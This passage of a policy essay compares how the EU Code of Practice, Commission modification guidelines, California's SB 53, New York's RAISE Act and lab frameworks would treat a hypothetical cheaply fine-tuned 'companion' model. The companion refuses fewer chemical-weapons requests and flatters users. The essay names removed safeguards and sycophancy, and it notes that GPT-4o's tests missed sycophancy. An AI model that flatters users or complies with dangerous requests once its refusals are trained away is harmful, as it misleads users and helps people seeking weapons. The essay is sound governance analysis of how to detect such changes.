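Heron's companion meets the condition on benchmarks. It fails the one on known differences, at least for chemical weapons, because a developer can easily foresee that a model that refuses fewer dangerous requests will help more of the people making those requests. The companion's new character counts against it only if it increases a systemic risk such as large-scale manipulation. Merely giving a user too much praise is outside the Code's main concern.

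This is the only rule so far that names propensities and safeguards alongside capabilities, but it depends on what the developer knows. A developer that runs only quick benchmarks of chemistry or coding won't learn that refusals have fallen from 95% to 80%, so it could honestly report no known difference. That report would be harder to defend if the developer had trained the model to be more compliant.

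The Code also requires a signatory to update its report on a model when something materially undermines the case for accepting the risks. One of the Code's examples is a change in the model's propensities after further post-training. The second condition in Google's framework is nearly the same test, but Google applies it only after finding an increase in capability.

### One third of the original training compute

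The Code's conditions apply to the model's own provider. The company that licensed Heron 4's weights could become a provider itself by modifying the model. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model if the change uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Its duties then cover only the modification.

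To see how far away the companion is, suppose Heron 4 has a trillion parameters and took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. If the 10,000 conversations average 1,000 tokens, they contain 10⁷ tokens, and one pass through them takes

6 × 10¹² × 10⁷ = 6 × 10¹⁹ operations.

A third of the original compute is 10²⁶ operations, about 1.7 million times the compute used to train the companion. To reach it, the company would have to train Heron 4 on some 17 trillion tokens, which is more like pretraining a model than customising one. When a modifier doesn't know the original compute for a model with systemic risk, the guidelines substitute a third of 10²⁵ operations, which is still more than 50,000 times the companion's training compute.

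The Commission is concerned with whether a modification significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and it presents the compute threshold as an indication of this. A small modification with a large effect on risk could therefore, in principle, give a company a provider's duties for the model, but a company that uses a millionth of the threshold compute will assume it has none.

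If Heron's own developer makes the companion, the one-third rule doesn't apply. The Commission treats a provider's later training as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the developer keeps its existing duties, including updating its report.

### Substantial modification in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers frontier models, which it defines as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk in the report.

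SB 53 doesn't define a substantial modification. It requires these large developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, serves as its framework for SB 53 and as the public summary of its safety framework under the EU Code. When it was published, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework for SB 53.

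California's SB 53 therefore covers the companion if Heron's developer has adopted a definition that includes changes in behaviour, but not if the definition refers only to capability. This arrangement lets developers adapt their definitions as they learn more, and the public can read them. The drawback is that each developer decides what triggers its own paperwork. The law doesn't cover the company that licensed the weights under either definition, because it applies to developers that have themselves used, or plan to use, frontier-scale computing power.

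New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million. That would have included some expensive smaller siblings, but not the companion, which is a cheap further-trained copy of the same size. The governor signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that made it more like California's law, so the developer's view of what counts as a substantial change is likely to matter in New York too.

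| Rule | What triggers it | Does the companion trigger it? |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, new capability assessment | Material rise in capability | No |
| Anthropic, analysis at public release | Significantly greater capability | No |
| Anthropic, Risk Report | Public release on the coverage date | Yes, after up to seven months |
| OpenAI, new assessment | Rise in capability, or earlier reports that no longer apply | Perhaps, if those reports relied on refusals |
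| EU Code, loss of "similarly safe" status | Known difference that could increase a systemic risk | Yes, if the developer knows refusals fell |
| EU guidelines, modifier becomes provider | A third of the original compute | No |
| SB 53, new transparency report | Substantial modification | Depends on the developer's definition |

### The case for simple thresholds

Regulators have good reasons to count the operations used in training. A company can calculate its training compute before it starts, so it knows in advance which duties it will have. Test scores are available only after training, and they depend on the prompts, the software around the model and the tester's skill. Officials can also check a compute figure without running the model.

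Cost also matters, because companies and hobbyists make many fine-tuned versions of open models, mostly for harmless purposes, and few of them could pay for an expert assessment of biological risks. Anthropic could afford one, but it still found that frequent comprehensive testing left its staff less time to improve the tests. In its recommendations for the industry, it proposes that one analysis might cover a broad category of models and that regulators should spare smaller developers unnecessary work.

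The objection is that compute predicts capability much better than it predicts behaviour. A large increase in training compute usually makes a model more capable, but training on a few hundred examples can remove its safeguards. Lowering the threshold wouldn't solve this. The companion's training used about one five-millionth as much compute as Heron 4's, and a threshold low enough to cover it would also cover almost every hobby project.

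It would be better to keep compute as the test of who needs a full assessment and add a quick comparison of behaviour for everyone else who releases a variant of a powerful model. Suppose the company that licensed Heron 4 sends the same 300 dangerous requests to the original and to its companion. If the original refuses 95% and the companion 80%, the standard error of the difference is at most about 2.6 percentage points, so the 15-point drop would be unmistakable. The company could run this comparison in an afternoon, and a rule could require it to test further or restore the refusals if the rate dropped by more than, say, 5 points.

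Someone would have to choose which behaviours to compare, and a short list will leave some out, as OpenAI's deployment tests for GPT-4o left out sycophancy. Automated judges also make mistakes, so a person should read some of the answers before anyone acts on the result. Still, the comparison would measure what changed in the companion, which the one-third rule doesn't.
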